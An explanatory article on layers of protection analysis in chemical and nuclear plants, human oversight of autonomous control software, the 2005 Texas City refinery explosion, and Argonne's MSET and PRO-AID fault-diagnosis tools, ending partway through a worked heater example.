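# Human oversight of autonomous operation in safety-critical industrial plants with layered protection

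## Layers of protection and the operator's place among them

Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear reactors hold materials that can burn, explode or poison people, often at high temperature and pressure. Their designers assume that any one safeguard will eventually fail, so they install several, each able to stop a fault from causing an accident. Most of these safeguards are equipment, such as control loops, shutdown systems and relief valves. One is usually the control-room operator, who hears an alarm, works out what is wrong and acts.

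Engineers are moving parts of the operator's work into software. Some programs diagnose faults or hold a plant within stated limits, others schedule repairs, and a few experimental ones respond to upsets on their own. Whether such a program makes a plant safer depends heavily on where it sits among the existing safeguards and what it shares with them. The process industries, such as chemicals, oil and gas, have a method for counting safeguards, with strict rules about what they may share.

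### One vessel and its five layers

In this example, a steel drum takes in gas from a compressor and passes it on through an outlet valve. The drum should run at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. All the figures for this drum are illustrative.

The innermost layer is the control loop. A transmitter measures the pressure, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the pressure the loop should hold. If the reading is above the setpoint of 10 bar, the controller opens the outlet valve slightly, and if it is below, the controller closes the valve slightly. A large plant has many such loops, which engineers collectively call the basic process control system.

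If the loop fails and the pressure climbs to 12 bar, an alarm sounds in the control room. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is happening and take effective action, such as stopping the compressor. The drum is now in an abnormal situation, meaning it has left the range the ordinary loops can handle but has not yet reached the limit for automatic shutdown.

That limit is 14 bar, where a safety instrumented system acts. The system has its own transmitter, logic and shut-off valve on the gas supply, and it closes that valve without human action. Engineers call this kind of automatic protective shutdown a trip. If the trip also fails, the gas pressure overcomes a spring at 16 bar and opens a relief valve, which releases the gas to a flare. The relief valve needs neither electricity nor software. The last layer is emergency response, which cannot save the drum but can reduce the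 harm once gas has escaped. It includes gas detection, water sprays, the site's own fire crew and then the town's.

Engineers usually draw this arrangement as an onion with the process at its core. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked since 1994 on the American committee for safety instrumented systems, traces the drawing to textbooks from about 1992. The drawing can mislead because it shows every layer as whole and separate from the next. A protection layer is any device, system or human action that can stop a hazardous sequence, and it is independent only if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer can disable it. Safety analysts spend much of their effort checking whether the layers really are independent.

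### Counting the layers

The usual method is layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, which the chemical industry developed in the 1990s. A team takes one cause and one consequence at a time. It estimates how often the cause occurs, lists the layers that stand between cause and consequence, and gives each layer a probability of failure on demand: the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it. Then the team multiplies:

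accident frequency = frequency of the cause × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

The full product also includes two kinds of probability, which the Process Safety Leadership Group, a British body of companies, trade unions and regulators, set out in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The first is the probability that the conditions needed for the cause to matter are present (a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it). The second is the probability of what happens after a release, such as the vapour igniting. The team then adds up the results for every cause of the same accident and compares the total with a target frequency.

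If the total is too high, the gap between it and the target determines how reliable a new or improved safety function must be. Engineers express that reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL), which applies to the complete function, from sensor through logic to valve. SIL 1 covers probabilities of failure on demand from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which covers 0.0001 to 0.00001. A SIL 2 function may therefore fail at most once in a hundred demands.

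For the drum, suppose that the control loop fails dangerously once in 10 years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. The operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. The shutdown function is SIL 2, taken at the weak end of its band, 0.01. The relief valve also fails once in a hundred demands. The product is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year,

or one burst drum in a million years. Emergency response earns nothing here, because the calculation counts bursts and emergency response does not prevent them.

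If a drum bursts on average once in a million years, a company with a thousand such drums would expect one burst every thousand years.

### When two layers share a part

Now suppose that the designer saved money by taking the 12-bar alarm from the transmitter that the control loop already uses, and that this transmitter freezes at 9.8 bar. Since the reading is below the 10-bar setpoint, the controller closes the outlet valve slightly to raise the pressure. The reading stays at 9.8, so the controller keeps closing the valve while the real pressure rises past 12 bar. The alarm stays silent because its input is also 9.8. Even an alert, well-trained operator sitting at the desk will do nothing, since nothing on the screen calls for action.

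In the calculation the operator's failure probability goes from 0.1 to 1:

| | Alarm with its own transmitter | Alarm on the control loop's transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Operator does not stop the rise | 0.1 | 1 |
| SIL 2 shutdown function fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Drum bursts | once in 1,000,000 years | once in 100,000 years |

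The drum has the same number of layers on paper but is ten times more likely to burst. Control loops also fail in other ways, however. If frozen transmitters cause only half of the failures and a broken controller causes the rest, the alarm still works in the second half of the cases, and the expected frequency is 5.5 bursts per million years instead of ten. The Process Safety Leadership Group allowed teams to treat such failures together or separately. Separating them lowers the estimate but requires good records of why loops fail, and the shared transmitter still accounts for most of the total.

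To get back to one in a million, the company could reduce the shutdown function's failure probability to 0.001, the boundary of SIL 3, or it could give the alarm its own transmitter, which is much simpler.

Layers that share no parts can still fail from the same cause. For example, the same deposit can plug two transmitters on separate connections to one drum. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires designers to check for such common causes, and Marszal quotes a note from it saying that plugging can affect both a relief valve and the sensors of the shutdown system. If the shutdown sensor and the relief valve each fail independently on one demand in a hundred, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand. A deposit that blocks both on one demand in a thousand raises that chance to about eleven in ten thousand. The drum with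 the separate alarm is then as likely to burst as the drum with the shared one. Several layers failed together at the Texas City refinery in 2005.

### What an operator's response needs

The value of 0.1 for the operator looks modest, and analysts often use it without much thought. British regulators examined it closely after the December 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where petrol had overflowed from a tank. The rules that the Process Safety Leadership Group wrote in response require a layer to be effective, independent and open to audit. An effective layer needs a means of detecting the hazard, deciding what to do and acting in time. Chambers (2016) shortened this to "detect – think – do" in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*.

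An alarm is only one of the three parts of a protection layer. The group sets these conditions for crediting the operator's response with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1:

- The alarm has to be independent of whatever started the trouble. If the tank gauge failed, an alarm from that gauge earns nothing.
- The operator's means of action has to be independent too. If the accident began with a valve that would not close, closing that valve is no remedy.
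- There has to be enough time to bring the plant to a safe state before the hazard develops.
- The correct action has to be known in advance, with written instructions, and the operators have to practise it.
- Someone has to be present and free to respond, and the alarm has to stand out from all the others that may be sounding.

The time condition is the easiest to quantify. In one of the group's examples, a fuel tank 20 metres high fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and the operator needs five minutes from the alarm to stop the flow completely. In that time, 100 cubic metres flow in and raise the level by 0.2 metres, so the alarm must be set at least 0.2 metres below the level at which the automatic trip acts. In another example, a company timed its staff in emergency exercises and then used ten minutes for every tank. If a vessel's pressure reaches the trip limit thirty seconds after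 the alarm, the operator has too little time to respond and should not be credited as a layer of protection, however skilled.

Chambers, an engineer at the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), was on the team that assessed every LOPA study British fuel depots submitted after Buncefield. He also helped write the group's guidance, so his agreement with it is not independent evidence, but he had seen how companies used the method. According to Chambers, HSE refuses credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor, acts through a valve that belongs to another layer, or has other work competing for their attention. He found that companies' claims for human reliability were often optimistic. Teams made them at a desk, without studying how operators did the task, or took an error rate from a source unrelated to the plant.

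Even with a perfect operator, the alarm layer could fail because its equipment can fail. The example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* give the sensor, logic, display and valve a combined failure probability of 0.045 when the alarm runs on ordinary control hardware, and 0.024 on SIL-rated hardware. For the whole layer to reach 0.1 on ordinary hardware, the operator may fail no more than about 6 times in 100. To claim 0.05 on the same hardware, a company would need an operator who fails only about once in 200 alarms, which is hard to believe of anyone under stress. The Process Safety Leadership Group warned that performance may get worse in an emergency.

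Regulators use the same limit. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten is a low-integrity function. If a larger reduction is claimed, the alarm, the operator and the valve together count as a safety instrumented system, with all the design and testing duties of IEC 61511. Under HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, inspectors still look for competent staff, a clear specification, regular testing, control over changes and, wherever reasonably practicable, independence from the control system in the lower class.

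### The cap on ordinary control

IEC 61511 treats the basic process control system with similar suspicion, and the limits matter for any new software, because much of it will run there. (The standard does not apply to nuclear reactors, which have their own.)

One limit is that an analyst may not assume that ordinary control fails dangerously less than 0.00001 times an hour. That is about 0.09 times a year, or once in eleven years, so the drum's control loop, at once in ten years, is already close to the best that anyone may claim. The Process Safety Leadership Group ruled out a lower figure even where a plant's history seems to support one, unless the company designs and runs the whole loop to the standard. It reasoned that engineers make small changes to ordinary control hardware and software without the checks they apply to a safety system, so past reliability may describe a system that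 no longer exists. According to Kenexis, people still complain about the rule in LOPA meetings, and under it a control loop with a very optimistic failure rate becomes a SIL 1 safety device, with the duties that go with it.

The standard also limits the credit an analyst may claim for ordinary control as a protection layer. Each function in the control system may count for a risk reduction of at most a factor of ten. The analyst may count up to two such functions as layers, or only one if a failure of the control system started the sequence.

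Marszal explains the rule with a fired heater, a furnace in which oil or gas flows through tubes above a flame. When the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst. A trip cuts the fuel, but restarting a furnace is slow and expensive, so many companies delay the trip and let the control system turn the flame down to a minimum. There may also be an alarm for hot tubes. If the pump fails and its switch is outside the control system, the company may count both the minimum flame and the operator's response to the alarm, for a combined factor of 100. If the flow control loop fails, the company may count only one of them. In practice that will be the alarm, because the minimum-flame function normally uses the flow sensor that has failed.

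Some companies give no credit to a control system that may have started the trouble, which the Process Safety Leadership Group called the simplest course. Marszal defends giving credit for two functions in the same control system. He uses fault-tree calculations, which trace how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. By his calculations, two functions that share only the central processor, and have separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves, can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but never 1,000. A spare controller does not change the result, because it takes over only when diagnostics detect a fault in the first controller, and some faults go undetected.

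### Automated and autonomous operation

The 14-bar trip and the spring-loaded relief valve act automatically, at limits that engineers chose years earlier. The operator's layer depends on judgement at the time of the event. When the 12-bar alarm sounds, the operator has to work out whether the pressure is really high or the transmitter is wrong, whether the outlet valve has stuck or a pipe downstream has plugged, and which of several actions fits.

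Argonne National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that develops software for reactors, distinguishes autonomous from automated operation. In autonomous operation, a machine exercises judgement to reach a decision. Automated operation means executing the task that follows from the decision. For example, a program operates autonomously if it determines that the outlet valve has stuck and therefore selects the procedure for a stuck valve. If the operator selects the procedure and the program only runs through the steps, the program is automated.

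US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in *Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities (Cybersecurity Licensing Activities)*. In their usage, an automated system responds at fixed setpoints or follows a fixed script, while an autonomous one decides from many inputs, states and trends. Their standard for full autonomy is much stricter than Argonne's, because it requires the system to cope for long periods with great uncertainty and with situations for which nobody programmed it. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed definitions. A vendor can therefore call a product autonomous by Argonne's definition even if it falls far short of the NRC staff's standard for full autonomy, so it is safer to ask which decisions the software makes.

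Three functions matter most for the operator's share of the work:

- **Fault diagnosis** works out which component or sensor has failed, as distinct from detecting that something is abnormal, and it sits between the alarm and the operator's action, at the "think" step.
- **Constraint-enforcing control** alters or refuses a command predicted to take the plant past a stated limit, and it sits just above the control loops, between them and the person or program that chooses the setpoint.
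- **Maintenance decisions** settle when to test, repair or ease the load on equipment, and they sit outside the row of layers but change the failure probability of every layer in it.

Argonne sorts the decisions by how quickly the fault develops. Slow faults, such as a pump wearing out, call for maintenance or for running the plant at lower capacity. Fast faults call for a control action or a change in the equipment's configuration, in time to avert a shutdown. Both responses come before the trip, which remains as a backup. If they work, the plant trips less often, which saves money and reduces thermal stress on the equipment.

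In a LOPA, the same software may receive very little credit. In 2009 the Process Safety Leadership Group considered simpler aids of this kind, such as programs that tracked tank movements or checked for stuck gauges. It declined to count them as protection layers because they were not managed to the standard of a safety system and because they relied on the operator who was already running the transfer. It accepted them only as support for the reliability claimed for that operator. The group also warned about operators who come to depend on an "assist" function to tell them when to act, because an analyst may then credit a human check that no longer exists.

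The drum shows how that could happen. A diagnosis program could expose the fault long before the trip by comparing the frozen 9.8 bar reading with a second measurement, the pressure at the compressor outlet. But a program that has only the frozen transmitter's reading will report that the drum is healthy, and an operator who trusts it is worse placed than one who checks a local gauge.

### Four degrees of human involvement

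A plant that adopts such software must decide what the operator will still do. Four arrangements are common, and they differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing.

| The person … | Who decides | Who carries out the action | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts on advice | the person | the person | no action follows |
| approves each action | the person, on the software's proposal | the software | no action follows |
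| can veto | the software, unless the person objects | the software | the action goes ahead |
| is informed afterwards | the software | the software | the action has already happened |

The published scale closest to the four arrangements is in the American nuclear guidance NUREG-0700, which Kim and colleagues reproduce. Its five levels, from manual to autonomous operation, do not match the arrangements exactly. "Operation by consent" is close to approving each action. "Operation by exception" combines approval and veto, since the software runs by itself in ordinary circumstances, but the operators must approve critical decisions and may step in. Kim and colleagues also note that one system can be at different levels for different tasks. The drum's software might diagnose a fault by itself and still need approval before it moves a valve.

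If the software only advises or waits for approval and the operator is busy elsewhere, the drum ends up roughly where it would have been without the software, and the trip follows at 14 bar. If the software acts unless the operator vetoes it, its own mistake can start a hazardous sequence, and the operator is the layer that should stop it. By the reasoning that applies to alarms, the operator should get credit as a protection layer only with an indication independent of the software and its sensors, enough time before the action takes effect, a known way to stop it, and practice in doing so. A ten-second veto window on a screen fed by the faulty transmitter meets none of these conditions. Oversight is meaningful when the person has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and a veto button provides only the authority.

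Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off that applies to all four arrangements. More automation may make the system more reliable, but studies have found that operators then tend to know less about the state of the plant, and so become less likely to take over successfully when they must.

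## Texas City, 2005: several layers failing together

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators had pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours while almost none came out. The tower had most of the protective layers that the drum in the first section had, including a control loop, alarms, operators and relief valves, but it had no automatic shutdown on high level. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency whose investigators held 370 interviews and tested the instruments.

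### The morning of the start-up

The tower was 52 metres tall and separated raffinate, a mixture of hydrocarbons used in petrol and jet fuel, into a light part and a heavy part. Feed entered near the middle. A furnace heated liquid from the bottom and returned it to the tower, so the light part rose as vapour and left at the top through a pipe running down the outside. The heavy part left at the bottom through a level control valve and went to storage tanks.

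After a month of maintenance, the night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. and stopped when the level display read 99 percent. The day shift resumed at 9:51 with the outlet valve closed, and soon lit the furnace. The Board later calculated the true levels:

| Time | True level | Displayed level | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 4 m | 2.7 m | stopped filling |
| 11:16 a.m. | 20 m | 2.6 m | lit two more furnace burners |
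| 11:50 a.m. | 30 m | 2.6 m | increased the furnace fuel |
| 12:42 p.m. | 43 m | 2.4 m | cut the fuel and began opening the outlet valve |
| 1:04 p.m. | 48 m | 2.4 m | had more liquid leaving than entering |

At 1:14 p.m. liquid overflowed into the vapour pipe. Its weight raised the pressure at the foot of the pipe from about 1.4 to 4.4 bar, and the three relief valves there opened. For six minutes they sent liquid to a blowdown drum, an emergency discharge vessel with a stack open to the air. Liquid shot about six metres above the stack, fell, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling diesel pickup probably ignited at 1:20.

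All the dead were contractors in or near office trailers, and none had any part in the start-up. BP had placed the nearest trailer 37 metres from the drum to serve maintenance work on a different unit. BP's pre-startup review required managers to confirm that people not involved in the start-up had left the area, but nobody carried out the review.

### A level reading that fell as the liquid rose

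The level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre band near the bottom of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that band, the reading should have stayed at 100 percent. Instead it drifted down from 97 to 78 percent over about three hours.

This type of transmitter senses the apparent weight of a body hanging in the liquid. The body seems lighter as the liquid rises around it, but once the liquid covers it completely, only a change in the liquid's density can alter the reading. The raffinate became less dense as the furnace heated it, so the body seemed heavier and the display showed a falling level. The calibration did not match the density of the hot raffinate, probably because BP had let the instrument's data sheet go out of date. The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, believed the reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed.

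Two alarms should have warned him. The first used the same transmitter and was set at 72 percent. It sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed active all morning, but the night shift had already acknowledged it. An experienced operator would also have learned little from it, because in 19 start-ups over five years, including this one, the level passed the alarm limit 65 times and the tower spent more than 50 hours in alarm.

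The second alarm was designed to be independent of the transmitter, with its own separately wired switch set at about 78 percent. Worn, misaligned parts had jammed the switch, so the alarm never sounded. The night shift did not notice, and neither the procedure nor the training gave the level at which it should have gone off. The day operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. He could not check by eye because the tower's sight glass, a window onto the liquid, had been unreadable for several years due to residue.

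The three instruments that failed together were separate, but they all depended on the refinery's maintenance. Operators had reported both the transmitter and the sight glass. BP replaced the leaking valves that had prevented repairs, but its supervisors postponed work on the transmitter until after the start-up because the schedule left too little time. The day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped technicians who were testing the critical alarms, again for lack of time, and initialled the checks as complete. A LOPA team that credited the operator's response to the second alarm would have counted a layer that no longer worked. BP had not yet done a LOPA for this unit and planned its first for 2008.

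### Feed in and product out

The flow readings could have exposed the error. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving as heavy raffinate. In metric units that is about 132 cubic metres an hour in and 27 out, a surplus of 105. A metre of this tower holds about 11.3 cubic metres, so

rise in level = 105 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 9 metres an hour.

Starting from the displayed level of 2.7 metres at 9:51, an operator using only these readings would have estimated about 16 metres by 11:16, when the display showed 2.6. That estimate would have been good enough to justify stopping the feed, even though it was too low. The outflow reading was also wrong, and probably nothing was leaving. With zero outflow and the correct starting level of 4 metres, the same calculation gives between 20 and 21 metres, close to the Board's figure of 20.

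The control system made this comparison hard. It showed the feed on one screen and the product leaving on another, and it did not calculate the difference. The start-up procedure did not require the calculation, and the training did not cover it. The weakness was already known in the industry. In 1994 operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had filled a tower for hours with its outlet shut, and in 1997 HSE recommended displays with an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of the balance between flows in and out. Argonne's diagnosis software, described in the next section, makes such comparisons automatically.

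Operators still have to interpret a material balance. Liquid that does not leave the unit may be filling other equipment, and the board operator believed the heat exchangers and pipes were still empty, although the night shift had filled them. Some feed can also leave as vapour, though on this morning the vapour mostly condensed in the cold liquid above it. A balance also measures the amount of material and not its height, which was the danger here. By 1:04 p.m. 27,500 barrels a day were leaving, well above the feed rate, so the amount in the tower was falling, but the level kept rising because the liquid was expanding as it heated. The hot product leaving the tower also warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, so although opening the valve was the right action, doing it three hours late probably hastened the overflow.

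### The closed valve and the handover

The procedure required operators to put the level control valve in automatic, with a setpoint of 50 percent. Since the faulty reading never fell below 78 percent before the overflow, the controller would have kept signaling the valve to open. The control loop could therefore have drained the tower despite its faulty transmitter if the operator had not closed the valve by hand.

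One of his two reasons was habit. The level had swung sharply in 18 of the previous 19 start-ups, and losing it could leave the furnace without enough liquid and damage its tubes. Crews therefore controlled the valve manually and filled the tower well above 50 percent, taking the level beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of those start-ups.

The other reason was a misunderstanding. The board operator believed he had been told to send no heavy raffinate to storage, while the outside operators, who worked among the equipment, thought the instruction concerned the light product. Nobody wrote the instruction down. The shift directors had also left a morning meeting with the understanding that the unit would not start, because the storage tanks were thought to be full, but no one told the crew.

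A proper handover might have caught some of this, but BP had no rule requiring a formal one. The night shift should have told the day shift what it had filled, which steps remained and which instruments had behaved oddly. The operator who filled the tower worked from a satellite control room, did not record his steps in the procedure and left about an hour early. The day board operator spoke to a night colleague who had been running other units. His only other information was a log entry that read "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

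That supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit replaced him. Two technicians who knew it well were working elsewhere. The board operator was now running three process units by himself while starting up part of one. BP estimated that running the three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in steady operation. Company reviews in 1999 and 2001 had called for a second board operator during start-ups.

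He had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days, sleeping five or six hours a night. The Board estimated that he lost 1.5 hours of sleep each night, for an accumulated sleep debt of 43.5 hours. Others had worked 31 to 37 days without a break. The investigators judged that fatigue had probably contributed, citing the crew's repeated attempts to lower the pressure without asking why it was rising. That is a reasonable inference from work schedules and sleep research, but nobody measured the crew's alertness. Fatigue is also a poor explanation for the high filling, which had been normal practice for years.

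### The relief valves and the blowdown drum

The three relief valves kept the tower from bursting, as intended, but the equipment downstream could not handle the discharge. The blowdown drum and its stack could hold about 86 cubic metres. The valves released 197 cubic metres at about 32 a minute, while the drain to the sewer could carry away at most 14 a minute. The drum and stack filled within minutes, and about 29 cubic metres came out of the top of the stack.

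A high-level alarm on the drum should have warned the crew, but its float was damaged. Technicians had tested the alarm by pushing the float with a rod, which showed that the switch worked but did not reveal the damage. When the tower pressure jumped, the board operator announced by radio that the drum alarm had not sounded, and continued to treat the problem as trapped gas. This was the second time that day that a failed alarm had supported the wrong diagnosis. In the Board's view, a working drum alarm might have given the crew time to sound the emergency alarm and some people time to leave.

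Refineries commonly send such discharges first to a drum large enough to hold the liquid and then to a flare, which burns the gas. The Texas City drum was a 1950s design with no flare. Amoco, which owned the refinery until its merger with BP in 1999, had a standard that required replacing such stacks during major modifications, but in 1997 it replaced this one with similar equipment. In 2002 BP was building a flare line nearby and could have connected the unit to it, but chose a smaller line and saved $150,000. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that the investigators determined a flare system would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity.

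BP's hazard analyses also never covered a tower overflowing into the drum. One safety review classed overfilling as not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm, yet BP never put those instruments on its list of critical equipment. The American Petroleum Institute's guide to relief systems listed 16 causes of overpressure, but not liquid overfill.

### What the operators could have known

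The board operator knew that the outlet valve was shut and that feed was entering, but the system showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving through that valve, which should have made him doubt at least one instrument. He could also see a level reading far above the procedure's 50 percent and, from 12:41 p.m., a clear rise in pressure. By then he was worried about the lack of outflow and discussed it with a colleague, which shows that he had enough information to reach part of the right diagnosis.

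He could not read the true level because no working instrument measured it. He did not know that the second alarm had jammed, that the night shift had filled the surrounding equipment, or that liquid was collecting in the blowdown drum. BP had not taught him why a high level was dangerous. Its operating limits for the tower covered pressure but not level, and its training did not cover overfilling. He had no simulator to practise on. Between 1998 and 2004, BP had cut the training department serving the site from 28 people to eight.

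BP's own investigation put more weight on the crew. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported that the company named its personnel's failure to follow procedures as one of the critical factors. The four factors listed in Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) also include the siting of trailers and the design of the blowdown stack. But records of earlier start-ups suggest that the departures from procedure were more than a lapse by this crew. Managers had access to five years of data showing the same departures, and they certified the procedure as up to date every year.

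### Would more automation have prevented it?

The Board found that even with every instrument working, the tower depended on operators to act correctly and in time, because it had no automatic shutdown or interlock on high level. The safeguards it listed as possible additions were:

- a control that reduces and then stops the feed as the level rises;
- a shutdown of the furnace heating the tower on high level;
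- relief discharges routed to a large liquid-collecting drum and a flare.

It recommended redundant instruments and a safety instrumented system where overfilling could have severe consequences. Eight years earlier, after Milford Haven, HSE had recommended an automatic device such as a feed shutdown.

A working trip would almost certainly have stopped this accident, but whether it worked would have depended on its sensor. A trip set to cut the feed at a reading of 90 percent would have acted during the night if BP had connected it to the faulty level transmitter, which reached 99 percent, but not if BP had used the separate level switch, which had jammed. The rules on independence favour a separate sensor, which here would have been the worse choice unless someone had tested it. The trip would also have interrupted most of the earlier start-ups, so BP would have had to fix the swings in level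 or face regular pressure to raise the limit or bypass the trip.

The tower had one relevant automatic protection, a trip that shut down the furnace if the flow of liquid through it became too low. Operators said they kept the tower's liquid level high partly to avoid setting off this trip. The trip therefore gave them a reason to overfill the tower, which had no trip to protect against a high level.

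Poor management weakened two computer programs at the refinery. One recorded when a unit ran outside its limits, and BP told senior managers that it was an important control on risk. But the program had no upper limit for the liquid level in this tower, and BP had never switched on its automatic reports to operations managers. The other program tracked repairs, but it let staff close a job without doing the work and was not set up to flag instruments that failed repeatedly. Better software would have had the same gaps if nobody had entered the limit or confirmed the repair.

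A 2002 BP study linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending, and found that capital spending had fallen by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000. Those budgets are less directly connected to one jammed switch. The supervisors who postponed the transmitter repair and stopped the alarm checks were short of time, and a better-funded refinery can also rush a start-up. The evidence does indicate that BP repeatedly learned of faults and left them unrepaired, and that an automatic trip would have needed the same technicians, test procedures and time as the alarms that failed.

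In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another distillation tower during a start-up. The outlet valve was closed, and the newly installed level transmitter had failed.

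## Diagnosing faults from physical balances: Argonne's PRO-AID

The flow displays at Texas City showed far more liquid entering the tower than leaving it. That surplus was plainly abnormal, but it could have come from a wrong reading on either flow meter, a leak, or liquid collecting somewhere in the unit. To detect an anomaly, a program needs only a description of normal operation, which most plants can draw from their records. Diagnosing a fault also requires knowing how each fault changes the readings, and different faults often change them in the same way.

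Argonne has built software to detect faults and to diagnose them. Its detection program, MSET, learns what normal readings look like. Its diagnosis program, PRO-AID, checks whether the readings obey the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and identifies which faults could explain a violation.

### Detecting an anomaly from normal data

A common detection method in chemical plants is principal component analysis. Many readings in a running plant move together. When production rises, for example, so do the flows, the pump power and the heat supplied. The method takes records of normal operation and finds a few combinations of readings that account for most of the variation. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the current values of these combinations, measured from their averages, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are their normal variances, the program monitors two statistics:

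T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

Q = squared distance between the actual readings and the readings rebuilt from t₁, t₂, …

T² grows when the plant's readings change together in their usual pattern but by an unusually large amount, and Q grows when they depart from that pattern. Suppose two flow meters in one pipe normally read between 90 and 110 and agree to within 1. If both read 130, T² rises and Q stays small. If one reads 95 and the other 105, Q rises sharply, but an ordinary alarm on either meter does not go off because each reading is within its normal range.

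*OperAItor* (2026), a study of fault handling in a simulated chemical process, tracked both statistics, which stayed below their alarm thresholds until the researchers injected a fault. The monitor confirmed a stopped pump within 2 minutes, a loss of condenser cooling within 1.5 minutes and a biased pressure sensor within 1 minute. The sensor bias raised Q first, because the pressure reading no longer matched the others. T² responded strongly only after the controller had acted on the false reading and changed the process itself.

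Argonne National Laboratory describes its Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET) as having two parts. The first learns how the signals vary together in normal operation and uses the latest readings to estimate what each signal should be. The second applies a sequential probability ratio test to the difference between measurement and estimate, adding up evidence from each reading until there is enough to decide between "faulty" and "normal".

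Engineers choose how strong the evidence must be. If they accept a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of a missed fault, a shift as large as the random noise takes about nine readings to confirm. The test restarts after every decision, so at one reading a second, a healthy signal would cause a false alarm about every 15 minutes. Practical settings have to be far stricter, which delays the detection of real faults.

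*Application of a model-based fault detection system to nuclear plant signals* describes how researchers from Argonne and Florida Power applied MSET to reactor signals. *Uncertainty analysis for multivariate state estimation in safety-critical and mission-critical maintenance applications* lists later uses of MSET in aerospace, manufacturing and ship propulsion.

A program that learns from data from normal operation depends on what people have accepted as normal. Operators at Texas City regularly overfilled the tower during start-ups, so a model trained on records of those start-ups could have treated overfilling as normal.

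Identifying the cause from data alone is harder. Engineers need examples of each fault at several degrees of severity to train a program to do it. Plants rarely have these examples, so someone has to simulate the faults. Argonne National Laboratory points out that each plant then needs its own simulation model, prepared by a specialist. Argonne has some interest in stressing this difficulty because it developed PRO-AID to avoid the work, but plants do have few recorded failures.

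### From a piping diagram to a list of suspects

According to Menser (2024) in *Staying Ahead of the Curve*, Argonne began work on PRO-AID in the 1990s and has since rewritten the software. The user supplies the piping and instrumentation diagram, the standard drawing of a plant's pipes, equipment and sensors. The program then assembles a model from a library of components such as valves, pumps and heat exchangers (Argonne National Laboratory).

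Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, give the equations. For steady operation they reduce to three kinds of balance:

mass: total flow in = total flow out

momentum: pressure in − pressure out = a + b × flow + c × flow²

energy: heat carried in = heat carried out

The program finds a, b and c by fitting the equation to readings from a period when engineers assume the plant is healthy. So PRO-AID also learns from normal data, but physics fixes the form of each relation in advance.

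Older reactors have few sensors, so many balances lack a reading. The program can sometimes calculate a missing flow or temperature from other balances and use the result as a "virtual sensor". This value carries the errors of all the readings used to calculate it, which makes faults slower to detect. The method cannot supply a missing pressure, because the pressure loss along a pipe is too large to ignore and changes with the flow.

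Each equation then gives a residual, which is one side minus the other. In a healthy plant the residual differs from zero only because of noise and small modelling errors, and a statistical test detects when the difference is too large for these to explain. For every residual the program stores the faults that could disturb it, including faults in the sensors behind a virtual sensor. It works backwards from the disturbed residuals to the faults that would explain them. This reasoning is qualitative because it considers only which residuals have moved, not by how much. A probabilistic version also ranks the possible faults, taking into account how often each one occurs.

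For faults that develop quickly, Argonne applies the same idea to trends. For example, if the pressure upstream of a valve rises while the flow through it falls, the valve may be closing.

The steady balances assume that nothing accumulates. During a start-up like the one at Texas City, operators fill equipment on purpose, so these balances would wrongly point to a leak or a faulty flow meter. Diagnosing faults during a start-up requires the full mass equation, which accounts for the growing contents.

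### A heater with two flow meters

In this illustrative example, 10 kilograms of water a second pass through flow meter A, an electric heater and then flow meter B. The heater supplies 420 kilowatts, which warms the water by 10 °C, and the pressure drops by 2 bar across it. The three residuals are

mass = A − B

pressure = measured pressure drop − 0.02 × A²

heat = heater power − 4.2 × A × temperature rise

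If meter A wrongly reads 11, the mass residual becomes 1. The predicted pressure drop becomes 2.42 bar instead of 2, and the predicted heat becomes 462 kilowatts instead of 420. The error affects all three balances because each uses meter A's reading.

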